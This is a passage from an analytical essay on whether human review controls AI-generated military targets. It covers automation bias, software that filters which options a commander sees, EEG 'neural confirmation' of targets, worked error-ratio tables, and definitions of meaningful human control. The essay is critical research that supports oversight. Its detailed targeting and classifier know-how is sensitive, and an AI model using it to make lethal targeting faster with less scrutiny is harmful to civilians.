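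These tasks are too short to cause much fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its participants judged ten aircraft. The Australian cadets watched twelve films of about 20 seconds each. But reviewers in a war may assess dozens of targets a day for months.

Participants in the West Point experiment also had no quota to meet and no commander waiting for more targets. RUSI attributes the reported haste in Gaza to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce and approve many targets, and tired analysts. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini similarly argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, mental limits and opaque software combine to marginalise human judgment. The West Point experiment lacked most of these pressures, so it measured what individuals do when they are free to decide for themselves.

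The laboratory results are therefore compatible with the testimony from Gaza. Officers may be wary of AI when they have time to think and nobody is pressing them, but still approve its targets in seconds when a superior has authorised them to skip the checks. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such orders with teams in a laboratory.

The aircraft and shooting tasks also tested only perceptual errors, wrong identifications that a person can catch by looking at the image. In the easier West Point rounds, everything participants needed was on the screen or in the guide. The strike on the school in Minab involved a status error, and someone who resists a wrong label on an aircraft might not question an old intelligence record.

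The volume of targets can also outweigh officers' aversion to algorithms. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At that rate the system would generate 18,250 a year, and officers who refused half of them would still approve more than 9,000, about ninety times as many as the human-led process finds. Shereshevsky worries about this even when every target is lawful, because armed forces have until now left many lawful targets alone, partly for lack of capacity to find and attack them all.

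### Targets and explanations that the reviewer never sees

All of these experiments measure how people respond to the information in front of them. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that they miss an earlier problem, which is that the software has already selected which options reach the commander. With automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the commander sees only the recommended target and can approve or reject it, but has no way of knowing what else was available.

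The missing alternative may be another target or another explanation of the same evidence. In the farmyard example, the software might have scored "launcher" as somewhat more likely than "truck with pipes" but shown the reviewer only the first label. A reviewer who is neither biased towards the software nor averse to it could weigh that label sensibly and still make the wrong decision, because nothing on the screen suggests pipes. Training people to be more sceptical would help only if they could look up what the software had left out.

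Talbert's evidence is mostly illustrative. In a training exercise, an AI system monitored hotel cameras while a person playing an enemy of Talbert's team left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's footage a low priority and promoted footage with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that someone had left, an analyst searched the recording and recognised the person's uneven walk. The software had worked as designed, and the analyst could correct the mistake only because the original footage was still available and there was a reason to search it.

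The trap resembles an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. An analyst who has the full video open but stops looking at it commits an error of omission, because they could reasonably have noticed what the software missed. In the trap, the analyst receives only the clips the software selected and can't see what it left out. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure errors of omission, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

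Human staffs also decide what commanders see, and Talbert accepts that the problem is older than AI. A tired intelligence officer can leave out a doubt as easily as a program can. To test whether software makes this worse, an experiment could give some participants all the footage and others only the software's selection. Speed is one reason to expect that software does make it worse. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* points out that AI can produce recommendations faster than people can question them, which leaves less time to ask a colleague what is missing.

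Brain-signal systems depend on the same kind of selection, because an operator's brain can respond only to the images it is shown. In the US Army Research Laboratory's design for armoured vehicles, the commander's screen would not have shown the armed figure that the standard selection method missed.

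## What a brain response to a target records and what it leaves out

When a military says a human confirmed a target, it could mean that the person's visual system registered a match with what they were looking for, that the person believes the object is a target, or that the person has decided it may be attacked. In ordinary decisions these usually occur together. Neural confirmation separates them because the equipment relies on the brain's response in the first second after the image appears, when the operator may still be thinking.

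### Match, belief and decision

Suppose an operator is searching for rocket launchers when a truck carrying irrigation pipes appears for a fifth of a second. The operator's brain responds because the long tubes match what the operator is looking for, but a moment later the operator may realise that they are pipes and so not believe that the truck carries a launcher. Now suppose the truck does carry a launcher but is next to a farmhouse with a family inside. The operator may correctly believe that it is a launcher and still conclude that an attack would be disproportionate. The brain response to the tubes could look much the same in both cases.

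A P300 is fairly good evidence of a match, but surprise can also produce one. *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the P300 as a response to "novel or task-relevant stimuli", so a burning bus might evoke one in someone looking for launchers. In 2011 Ries and colleagues described brain signatures "specific to visual target recognition", which is reasonable when targets are the only unusual images in a stream but too strong otherwise.

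The P300 is weaker evidence of belief. It is not evidence of a decision to attack, because it also occurs when people have nothing to decide. *EEGFaceSem* recorded a P300 in participants who had no decision to make about the faces they saw.

A click is in one respect better evidence of a decision than a brain response to a target, because the person knew what the button did and could have left it alone. The same is true of Koecke's "Mode A", in which a soldier finds a target, judges its status and then fires by imagining the push of a button. Mode A reads the brain, as neural confirmation does, but it reads a command that the soldier chose to send.

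A click proves only that someone gave the command. They may have clicked because a superior told them to adopt the list, or because they assumed a lawyer would check it later. A click is also poor evidence of a match or a belief, since an operator can approve a target without looking at the picture. The P300 is better in that respect, because an image the operator never saw cannot evoke one.

Neither signal shows that the person judged the attack to be lawful. In Koecke's summary of the reactive "Mode B", the weapon fires if the soldier "deems the target lawful", but the response can reflect lawfulness only if it is visible in the image and the operator is searching for it. A 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report has a similar gap. Ries and colleagues explain that soldiers in the field may need to tell images of civilians from images of insurgents, but their experiment had participants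 distinguish moving people, moving objects and people standing still. Those categories look different on a screen, while a civilian and an insurgent may not.

### What the response depends on

The same picture can evoke a large or small brain response depending on what the operator is looking for. *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification* (2025) relied on this when it showed infrared images to 20 people at five a second. Before each stream, a text named one of five object types as the target, and the other four served as background, so a picture that was a target in one block was background in another.

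Whoever writes the instructions therefore decides what a "yes" means. AFCEA's *For Combat-Ready Robots, Add a Dash of Humanity* describes an Army experiment in which soldiers looked for signs of danger, such as an armed man or a table on its side that might hide a bomb. They also had instructions to look for non-threats, including unarmed people. If both kinds of image mattered to the task, an engineer could not tell from a P300 alone which kind the soldier had found.

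The P300 grows as targets become less frequent, a finding that the review *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* credits to Connie Duncan-Johnson and Emanuel Donchin. It also grows with the gap since the last target, according to research cited in *You Have Reached Your Destination*. That paper adds that the size of a reward affects the P300. If the reward effect holds for targeting, praise or pressure for finding targets could change an operator's brain response even when the images stay the same.

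The brain response also depends on how easy the target is to see. In one of the 2014 Army experiments, 13 people watched screenshots from a video game at five per second and looked for a soldier carrying a gun. Everyone spotted some of the soldiers, but nobody spotted certain others who were distant, half hidden or camouflaged. The classifier's score rose with visibility, so a high score indicated that the soldier was easy to see, not certainty that he was a proper target. The response to a barely visible soldier also tended to arrive late, and a classifier tuned to a fixed moment can miss it.

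The operator's attention also varies. Ries and colleagues measured its effect with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen target image higher than a randomly chosen non-target. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When ten people had to watch two image streams at once, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.69. (The report's summary gives 0.86 and 0.75, a similar drop.) An easier second task, pressing a key when a green dot appeared on a map, left the AUC unchanged at 0.84, but participants then missed more dots. In a separate analysis of eight people, the alpha brain rhythm was stronger about ten seconds before stretches in which they missed every target, so some lapses may be detectable before they cause a miss.

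The evidence on fatigue is less consistent. Touryan, Apker and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating endogenous changes in task performance from EEG*, showed 25 people five photographs a second in six ten-minute blocks. Participants pressed a button when they saw an object such as a chair or a door. After the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each picture, accuracy fell over the hour. Within blocks, significant declines in accuracy or speed were about four times as common as improvements. These results concern button presses, however, and the P300 itself may be less affected. The review *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* cites one study in which long work left the P300 unchanged and another in which it became slightly smaller and later.

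Faster image streams save time but generally make the brain response harder to detect. Lees, McCullagh and colleagues (2020), in *Speed of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation of Pictures, Numbers and Words*, compared rates between 2.5 and 10 images a second and found that speed affected how accurately a classifier detected targets. In the Army experiments, the average AUC was 0.93 at two images a second and 0.875 at five, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

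Rapid presentation may also change how readily people report a target. In *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, 44 people searched images that were either whole or cut into pieces shown one after another, and reported targets themselves, without an EEG classifier. Cutting up the images raised the share of targets found from 50 to 65 per cent and the false alarm rate from 10 to 17 per cent. Hits rose more than false alarms, so the method did help, but the researchers suspect that some participants had begun to report targets on weaker evidence.

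Talking and moving also add noise. *From Lab to Life* warns that head and body movements can severely contaminate the recording and hide the P300, which is a problem for using the method in a moving vehicle.

The last step is setting the threshold. *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) points out that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the use. A spelling program can tolerate occasional errors, whereas a wheelchair needs high reliability. Such systems can often wait for the same item to appear several times and combine the responses. An operator watching live video can't wait for repeats, so Ries and colleagues ran a delayed copy of the stream beside the original, which gave the operator a second look at each suspected target. Combining the two responses raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.87.

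Combining the responses of five people who saw the same target from different angles raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.99. This works because the noise in one person's recording is mostly unrelated to the noise in another's. It would not correct a mistake they all share, such as looking for the wrong thing because they were instructed to.

### How accurate the readings are

The most useful recent figures come from *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 43 people viewed satellite images at ten a second, and 6 per cent of the images contained targets. Each task had two types of target that look alike, and the classifier had to detect whether an image contained a target and, if so, identify which type. One version of the classifier used only EEG, and another added eye movements and pupil size.

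| Targets | Hits, EEG only | False alarms, EEG only | Hits, EEG and eyes | False alarms, EEG and eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and non-civil aircraft | 57% | 21% | 59% | 12% |
| Storage tanks and similarly round "centers" | 65% | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| Harbours and car parks | 60% | 18% | 64% | 9% |

The false-alarm rates follow from two published averages. Balanced accuracy is the average success rate over the three categories (non-targets and the two types of target), and recall is the average over the two types of target. The success rate on non-targets is therefore three times the balanced accuracy minus twice the recall. For aircraft with EEG only, that is 3 × 64.22 − 2 × 56.70 = 79.26 per cent, so the classifier raised false alarms on about 21 per cent of the non-targets.

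A hit in this table means that the classifier also got the type right, so some of the 43 per cent of aircraft counted as misses were detected but assigned the wrong type. Li and colleagues say the brain responses to the two types are very similar, which is to be expected because participants were looking for both. The distinction between civil and non-civil aircraft is the closest that any of these experiments comes to a legal one, but a person can often make it from the shape of the aircraft.

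The test conditions favored the technology. Participants averaged about 24 years old and sat with their chins on a rest, and the classifier had been trained on other recordings of the same person doing the same task. A military might want to skip that preparation for a new operator or a new kind of target.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*, tested how well a classifier trained on EEG from one search task worked on different people doing another. They recorded 71 people, each of whom looked for planes in satellite images, cars in drone images or people in street scenes. The images appeared at ten a second, and about 4 per cent contained targets. With EEG alone, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correctly rejected non-targets) was between 75 and 85 per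 cent. It did worst when trained on people looking for cars and tested on people looking for pedestrians.

These rates would be low for confirming an attack but may be good enough for choosing which images to examine. In an Army simulation of a patrol, 14 people searched each crossroads for an armed figure. They took about 38 seconds on average when they steered a camera themselves, and about 14 seconds when they watched images at five a second and then checked the three with the highest EEG scores. Their accuracy was 80 per cent with the camera and 85 per cent with EEG, a difference that was not statistically significant. The EEG scores only flagged images for review, so participants could still reject a bad image before it counted.

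Asking people what they believe can work better than inferring it from their EEG. In the simulated drone flight by Baker and colleagues, the researchers combined participants' answers into imaginary teams and looked at cases where the votes were tied or nearly tied. In dim light, teams of 16 were right in 88 per cent of these cases when votes were weighted by EEG, and in 99 per cent when they were weighted by participants' stated confidence. In bright light the EEG method was worse than useless. Teams of eight were right only about 10 per cent of the time, because participants had made too few mistakes for the classifier to learn what a mistake looked like. The researchers still argue for using EEG because it is available before the person has finished deciding, while stated confidence is available only afterwards.

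### Whether reading the brain escapes automation bias

The timing is also the best reason to think a brain response could avoid automation bias. A P300 begins within about half a second of the image appearing. If the operator has seen only the image, and not the software's label, they cannot have weighed the label against what they saw. Koecke also places the response before conscious awareness. That claim is disputed, but the argument does not depend on it.

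Advice can change how experts read an image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestion could not have affected a response recorded before it appeared.

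Having the person judge first also helps without electrodes. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled if they had made up their own minds first. As in the aircraft task by Kahn and colleagues, the person's judgment is protected because it comes first. An operator could get the same protection by pressing a button before the label appears. This would add perhaps a second or two per image, and would record a more considered answer than a brain response does.

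The software can influence even an operator who sees no labels. When an algorithm has already chosen the images, an operator who knows this may expect most of them to show targets. The search instruction may also come from the same system, for example when it has nominated a "launcher" and someone asks the operator to look for launchers. The operator's brain would then be responding to a category the software had chosen.

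Past advice may also have lasting effects. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people sorted medical-looking images with the help of a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. People can go on making the same errors without the AI's help. If operators learn a targeting system's mistakes over weeks of use, hiding its labels for a fraction of a second will not undo that learning. A crew that has approved long tubes on trucks as launchers many times may well respond to the irrigation pipes too.

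An AI's behavior can also affect the P300 directly. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, participants saw an AI decide moral dilemmas about driverless cars. The brain response between 322 and 422 milliseconds was larger when the AI's decision was incongruent. The experiment did not involve finding targets, but it suggests that displaying a label beside an image during neural confirmation is risky. The operator's brain might respond to a surprising label, and the classifier could count that response as a "yes".

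The classifier may add its own bias. To improve accuracy on new tasks, Li and colleagues added a program that compares each image with the name of the target, such as "plane". The combined system's balanced accuracy rose to between 83 and 89 per cent. But the image program alone did better than EEG alone in five of the six comparisons. When the combined system was trained on cars and tested on pedestrians, adding EEG to the image program produced no statistically significant gain. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) also combines computer vision with brain responses, recorded from eight people.

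Combining EEG with image-analysis software makes sense for a search tool, where only the result matters, but it defeats the purpose of human confirmation. If one program nominates a truck and a second program, analyzing the same picture, supplies most of the "human" response, the operator's brain may have contributed very little to the approval. Anyone assessing such a system would need to know how often removing the EEG changes the verdict.

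No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether algorithmic advice biases a P300 to images of targets. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, the simulated-flight study with red and blue markers, comes close, but its participants could see the AI's advice while they decided, and they answered with a button. A direct test would show people the same image stream with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels, and compare both their brain responses and their later judgments. Researchers should also tell some participants that software chose the images and others that the order was random, since the expectation alone might change the response.

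Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports at most the claim that neural confirmation stops people from seeing a machine's advice and giving in to it, which is one way of deferring to a machine. It also removes scepticism, because a P300 to an unlabelled image occurs before the viewer can doubt the source of a recommendation. The Israeli soldiers who approved fewer strikes when software recommended them had time to consider where the recommendation came from.

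### A list that is already mostly targets

In the oddball streams that experimenters use, targets are rare. A list of algorithmic nominations is supposed to contain mostly real targets, and the better the software, the larger their share. If an operator viewed such a list image by image, targets would be the usual case and their P300s would shrink.

The P300 would not vanish if most images showed a target. *Evaluating a Semiautonomous Brain-Computer Interface Based on Conformal Geometric Algebra* notes that frequent stimuli can also evoke it, though rarity makes it larger. It is harder to say how much it would shrink in a targeting stream. *P300 response among children and adolescents* found smaller responses when targets made up 50 per cent of a series than when they made up 20 per cent, but that study used sounds and young listeners. Touryan and colleagues varied the share of target pictures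 between 1 and 11 per cent. More frequent targets made people press the button sooner but had no effect on how many they found. Those shares are all low, so the result is weak evidence about a list on which nine in ten images show a target.

A smaller P300 matters because the classifier's threshold is usually fixed in advance. If the classifier was trained on a stream with 5 per cent targets, targets in a stream with a higher proportion of them will tend to score lower than those in training, and it will miss more of them. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed targets but produce more false alarms.

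The obvious remedy is to pad the list with images that contain no target. If 90 of 100 nominations are right, which matches the error rate reported for Lavender, someone would have to add 800 images without targets to bring the real targets down to a tenth of the stream. (Lavender itself nominated people by name, so an operator would have had no target image to respond to.) The resulting 900 images would take three minutes to show at five a second. Padding would also make it harder for the operator to guess which images the software had nominated, and so might weaken the expectation that each nominated image shows a target.

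The choice of padding matters because the P300 also depends on how similar the targets are to the background. If the 800 extra images show empty fields, anything with wheels will stand out. The ten wrong nominations would make up only about 1 per cent of the stream, and the truck with the pipes could evoke as clear a response as a launcher. Testing whether the operator can tell the difference would require padding that includes plenty of tractors, lorries and pipes. The operator would have a fifth of a second to distinguish each of them from a weapon. Somebody would also have to check beforehand that none of the 800 images contained a real target.

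## How many wrong targets each kind of approval removes

Human approval makes a target list safer only if it stops wrong nominations more often than valid ones. A nomination is valid if the object is what the software says it is and is also a lawful target. One number then measures what a check contributes:

contribution ratio = chance of approving a valid nomination ÷ chance of approving a wrong one

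A check with a ratio of 1 may shorten the list, but the same share of the list is still wrong. A higher ratio multiplies the odds that an approved target is valid. If the software produces nine valid nominations for every wrong one, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a check with a ratio of 2 raises them to 18 to 1.

Wolf uses a simpler measure, the "detection rate", which is the share of the software's wrong nominations that the operator catches. But an operator who refuses 3 per cent of all nominations at random has a detection rate of 3 per cent and contributes nothing. This shows up in the ratio, which also includes the valid nominations that the operator refuses.

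### Errors that a picture can reveal

A good look at the picture can reveal a perceptual error, such as the truck with irrigation pipes, but usually not a status error, such as the one reported in Minab. Some cases are harder to classify. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building. Wolf treats this as an error of identification because nobody had decided that the embassy was a lawful target. But it belongs with the status errors in a count of what a glance can catch, because an operator looking at the picture would have seen a building, as expected.

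When software proposes people as targets based on data about them, a picture may be no help in catching errors. Wolf cites media reports that Israel's indicators of membership in an armed group included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. A photograph of a man shows neither, and it would look the same whether or not the software had misjudged him.

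Wolf describes two ways for an operator to catch a wrong nomination. In a plausibility test, the operator looks at the proposed target, and perhaps some of the data, and judges whether it looks right. The operator can also check information the software has not used. Neural confirmation can at best serve as a plausibility test, and only of the picture. Catching a status error usually requires information the software has not used, such as from a phone call to someone who knows the town.

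### A list of 1,000 nominations

The following example is illustrative. Software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid, 50 are perceptual errors and 50 are status errors.

Perfunctory approval passes 97 per cent of all nominations. Neural confirmation passes 90 per cent of images that look like the target class, including status errors, and 10 per cent of those that do not. Deliberate approval passes 95 per cent of valid nominations, 10 per cent of perceptual errors and 40 per cent of status errors.

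| | Perfunctory approval | Neural confirmation | Deliberate approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid nominations approved, of 900 | 873 | 810 | 855 |
| Perceptual errors approved, of 50 | 48.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Status errors approved, of 50 | 48.5 | 45 | 20 |
| Wrong share of all approvals | 97 of 970 (10.0%) | 50 of 860 (5.8%) | 25 of 880 (2.8%) |
| Contribution ratio | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

On these numbers, brain-signal confirmation is clearly better than perfunctory approval. It removes nearly half of the wrong targets, though it also rejects 90 valid ones, compared with 27 for perfunctory approval.

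Neural confirmation does better than perfunctory approval only because it rejects most perceptual errors. If all 100 errors are status errors, it approves 810 valid nominations and 90 wrong ones, so 10.0 per cent of its approvals are wrong, the same as for perfunctory approval. If all 100 are perceptual errors, it approves only 10 of them, and 1.2 per cent of its approvals are wrong. To one decimal place, deliberate approval does no better on that list.

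Better electrodes would not remove this dependence. A check based only on the image passes valid targets and status errors at the same rate, so its ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of errors that are status errors. When half are status errors, the limit is 2. Even a perfect image check would pass all 900 valid nominations and the 50 status errors, so 5.3 per cent of its approvals would be wrong.

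Deliberate approval can fail in the same way. If reviewers had only the outdated record that misled the software, and so approved status errors at the same 95 per cent rate as valid nominations, 52.5 of the 907.5 targets they approved would be wrong. That is 5.8 per cent, no better than neural confirmation. In this example, giving reviewers information that the software lacked therefore prevents about half of the wrong approvals they would otherwise make.

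### Which of these numbers rest on measurements

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 10 per cent error rate matches the figure reported for Lavender, but the even split between perceptual and status errors is arbitrary. No military has published how often its reviewers refuse sound and unsound nominations, so the 97 per cent and the three rates for deliberate approval are guesses. In experiments, West Point cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, which gives some support for the 10 per cent figure for perceptual errors, but there is no similar evidence for the 40 per cent figure for status errors.

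More evidence supports the rates for neural confirmation. In *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (2015), Marathe, Ries and colleagues showed 17 people simulated scenes of a desert city at two images a second. When the only rare images were of a person with a weapon, the neural classifier misjudged fewer than 10 per cent of the targets and fewer than 10 per cent of the empty scenes.

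The researchers then added an equal number of images of unarmed people. The classifier wrongly labelled about 39 per cent of these as targets, and the participants also became slower and less accurate. The results with these images are more relevant to a targeting list, because when software nominates the wrong object, that object usually resembles a real target.

The error rate for unarmed people was still high among the classifier's most confident answers. Marathe and colleagues also simulated sending the images the classifier was least confident about to a person, who they assumed would always be right given unlimited time. The person had to label about 30 per cent of all images to cut the error rate for unarmed people to 20 per cent. At one second per label, the whole job would take 60 per cent longer.

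Brain signals from a single showing of an image identify targets less reliably than signals combined from several showings. In *Single-trial classification of neural responses evoked in rapid serial visual presentation*, Cecotti, Eckstein and Giesbrecht had ten people count images containing a person. At ten images a second, the AUC was 0.853 for one showing and 0.967 when the classifier combined five. At two images a second, the AUC for one showing was lower, at 0.793. If the scores for targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.967 corresponds to passing about 90 per cent of targets and 10 per cent of non-targets, the rates in the example, and an AUC of 0.853 corresponds to passing about 77 and 23 per cent.

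Newer work in less artificial conditions doesn't reach 90 per cent either. *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking* (2025) tested whether a classifier could detect when people searching realistic scenes were looking at a target. It was right 72.5 per cent of the time with EEG alone, and at most 83.6 per cent with eye-movement data added.

A further problem with all these figures is that frequent targets evoke a weaker P300. The review *Brain-computer interface paradigms and neural coding* gives 20 per cent as the highest share of targets in a P300 system, and in *Deep Convolutional Architectures for EEG Classification* (2026) the share was 10 per cent. In the example, 95 per cent of the images look like the target class.

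Suppose the weaker response means only 70 per cent of those images pass the old threshold. Engineers could lower the threshold until 90 per cent pass again, but on the same bell-curve assumption, 30 per cent of the perceptual errors would then pass too. The table applies these rates to the original list, which has 50 errors of each kind.

| Neural confirmation | Target-like images passed | Perceptual errors passed | Wrong share of approvals | Ratio |
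|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.8 |
| Errors that resemble targets, as in Marathe and colleagues | 90% | 39% | 7.4% | 1.4 |
| One showing at ten a second, as in Cecotti and colleagues | 77% | 23% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| Weaker response, old threshold | 70% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Weaker response, lower threshold | 90% | 30% | 6.9% | 1.5 |

With the old threshold, the weaker brain response barely changes the share of approved targets that are wrong, but the military loses more valid targets because the system refuses 270 instead of 90. A commander who needs those targets has a reason to lower the threshold, which would put more civilians at risk.

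The result could be worse than any row in the table. On a list full of launchers, the truck with pipes is the unusual image, and unusual images can evoke a P300 even if they aren't targets. Marathe and colleagues suspect that many classifiers mainly detect rarity rather than targets. If the truck scores as high as the launchers, the ratio is 1. If it scores higher, the ratio drops below 1, and the approved list contains a larger share of errors than the original.

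### DARPA's test in 2012

The best published figures for a brain-signal check come from DARPA's threat-warning system. According to the agency's release, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding a person in an EEG cap cut these to five an hour, and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets.

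MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports the same result as a fall from 35 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Those percentages fit if the 2,304 "target events" an hour in DARPA's release were all the events the system examined, not just real targets.

If the five remaining false alarms were among the original 810, the brain-signal check passed about 0.6 per cent of the wrong nominations. It passed at least 91 per cent of the real targets that the software found, because the system as a whole detected 91 per cent of all real targets. On that assumption, the contribution ratio was at least 147, far higher than any in the worked example.

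The kind of error tested probably explains most of the gap. In *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*, Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues (2016) reused EEG recordings from 15 participants in the programme and described the targets as a person or a vehicle in a natural setting. False alarms were therefore scenes with neither, which are easy perceptual errors to recognise. A shepherd on a hillside would have counted as a correct detection. That is reasonable for a sentry system that only prompts a soldier to take a closer look, but it does not show whether the operator could have told the shepherd from a fighter.

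The setting was also favourable. MIT Technology Review reports that the participant watched recorded footage from military test sites. Waytowich and colleagues used recordings with one target for every nine background clips.

At DARPA's rates, brain-signal confirmation would remove nearly all of the perceptual errors from the list of 1,000 nominations but leave 45.5 of the 50 status errors. About 46 of the 865 approvals would be wrong, or 5.3 per cent. Fourteen years of better sensors and classifiers since then could hardly lower that figure, because it is already at the limit for a check based only on the picture.

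### What the checks cost in time

An operator viewing ten images a second could see all 1,000 nominations in 100 seconds. Spending 20 seconds on each, the figure from the Lavender testimony, would take 5.6 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

The estimate of 100 seconds is too low for the accuracy in the example. Cecotti and colleagues needed five showings to reach roughly those rates, which would take 500 seconds. DARPA's programme was also slower, according to Waytowich and colleagues, because participants saw short clips of five images, so the system made two decisions a second rather than ten.

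Padding the list to make targets rare adds more time. HRL Laboratories patented a version of this method, developed under a DARPA contract, in *Visual attention distractor insertion for improved EEG RSVP target stimuli detection* (2016). For a "target rich" sequence, the system calculates how many distractor images to add, mixes them in and reorders the sequence before the operator sees it. Since 950 of the 1,000 nominations look like targets, reducing them to a tenth of the stream would take 8,500 extra images. At two decisions a second, the operator would need about 79 minutes, which is still less than a quarter of the time perfunctory approval would take at 20 seconds per nomination.

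A neural flag with review would save little time on such a list. The classifier would send 860 nominations to the reviewers, who would need 143 hours instead of 167. If the two checks err independently, 2.3 per cent of the final approvals would be wrong, slightly less than with deliberate approval alone. The process would also reject about 130 valid targets. Flags save far more time when most images contain nothing of interest, as in DARPA's test.

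A fast check can also lead to more wrong attacks if a commander uses the saved time to approve more targets. At the rates in the example, neural confirmation of 10,000 nominations would result in 500 wrong approvals, compared with 25 from deliberate approval of 1,000 nominations.

### Why a better ratio is not yet control

Sorting a list well does not require a human. An image classifier that passed 90 per cent of target-like images and 10 per cent of the others would also have a ratio of 1.8, but its output would not count as human approval.

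The ratio is also an average over many nominations, but a person in control must be able to act on each one. A reviewer working from poor intelligence may approve more wrong targets than would pass neural confirmation, but still be able to ask for another picture, wait a day or refuse.

The ratio also doesn't account for proportionality. Approving all 900 valid nominations would count as a success even if every target was a launcher parked beside an occupied house.

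## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the arms-control debate in 2013, after British ministers told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, pointed out in an April paper on UK policy that this promise rules out very little unless the government explains what the human does. The group called for meaningful human control over each attack.

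Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have since proposed rival definitions of meaningful human control. They disagree most about whether the person has to be in control at the moment of the attack or earlier, when someone designs the weapon and decides where to use it.

### The first definitions

In November 2013 Article 36 sent diplomats a memorandum, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, with three requirements. The people planning and carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the system suggested that object. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The first requirement applies readily to algorithmic nominations. The officers who described Lavender did not have to find out why the software had picked a man,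 so their approvals would not have met it.

Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the West Point experiment, and Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the US policy on autonomous weapons, worried that such requirements could rule out too many weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they noted that people have long fired weapons at targets they cannot see. A Second World War bomber crew knew little about who was under its bombs and could not aim them accurately. A definition that rules out most weapons of the past century is a proposal to change how war is fought in general.

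"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer," a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Third, designers test the weapon, and the military trains its operators, well enough for them to control it effectively.

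In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two cases that they thought most people would reject. In the first, a machine applies force with no human control. In the second, a person presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". The standard was therefore meant to exclude perfunctory approval from early on.

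Roff and Moyes asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context. They also wanted timely human action, a chance to intervene, and accountability. Some of this has to happen before a war, when a military buys and tests the weapon, and some afterwards, when someone investigates what went wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

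These lists don't explain why information or a button should amount to control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. The process doesn't have to respond perfectly, but the person must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and be able to act on some of them.

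Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the **tracking** condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. The "system" here includes the operators and procedures as well as the machine.

Whether a system tracks a reason depends on what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose software nominates a real rocket launcher beside an empty farmhouse, a commander approves the strike, and a family then comes home. Their presence is a reason not to strike, and the system tracks it if a sensor or an observer would notice them and someone would then reconsider the attack. If the missile would hit the launcher regardless, the system does not track that reason, even though a human approved the target. The definition of perfunctory approval uses a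 similar comparison, since approval is perfunctory if the person would have approved almost any nomination.

The **tracing** condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Fischer and Ravizza apply the same reasoning to drunk drivers, who may be unable to respond to anything when they crash but are still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

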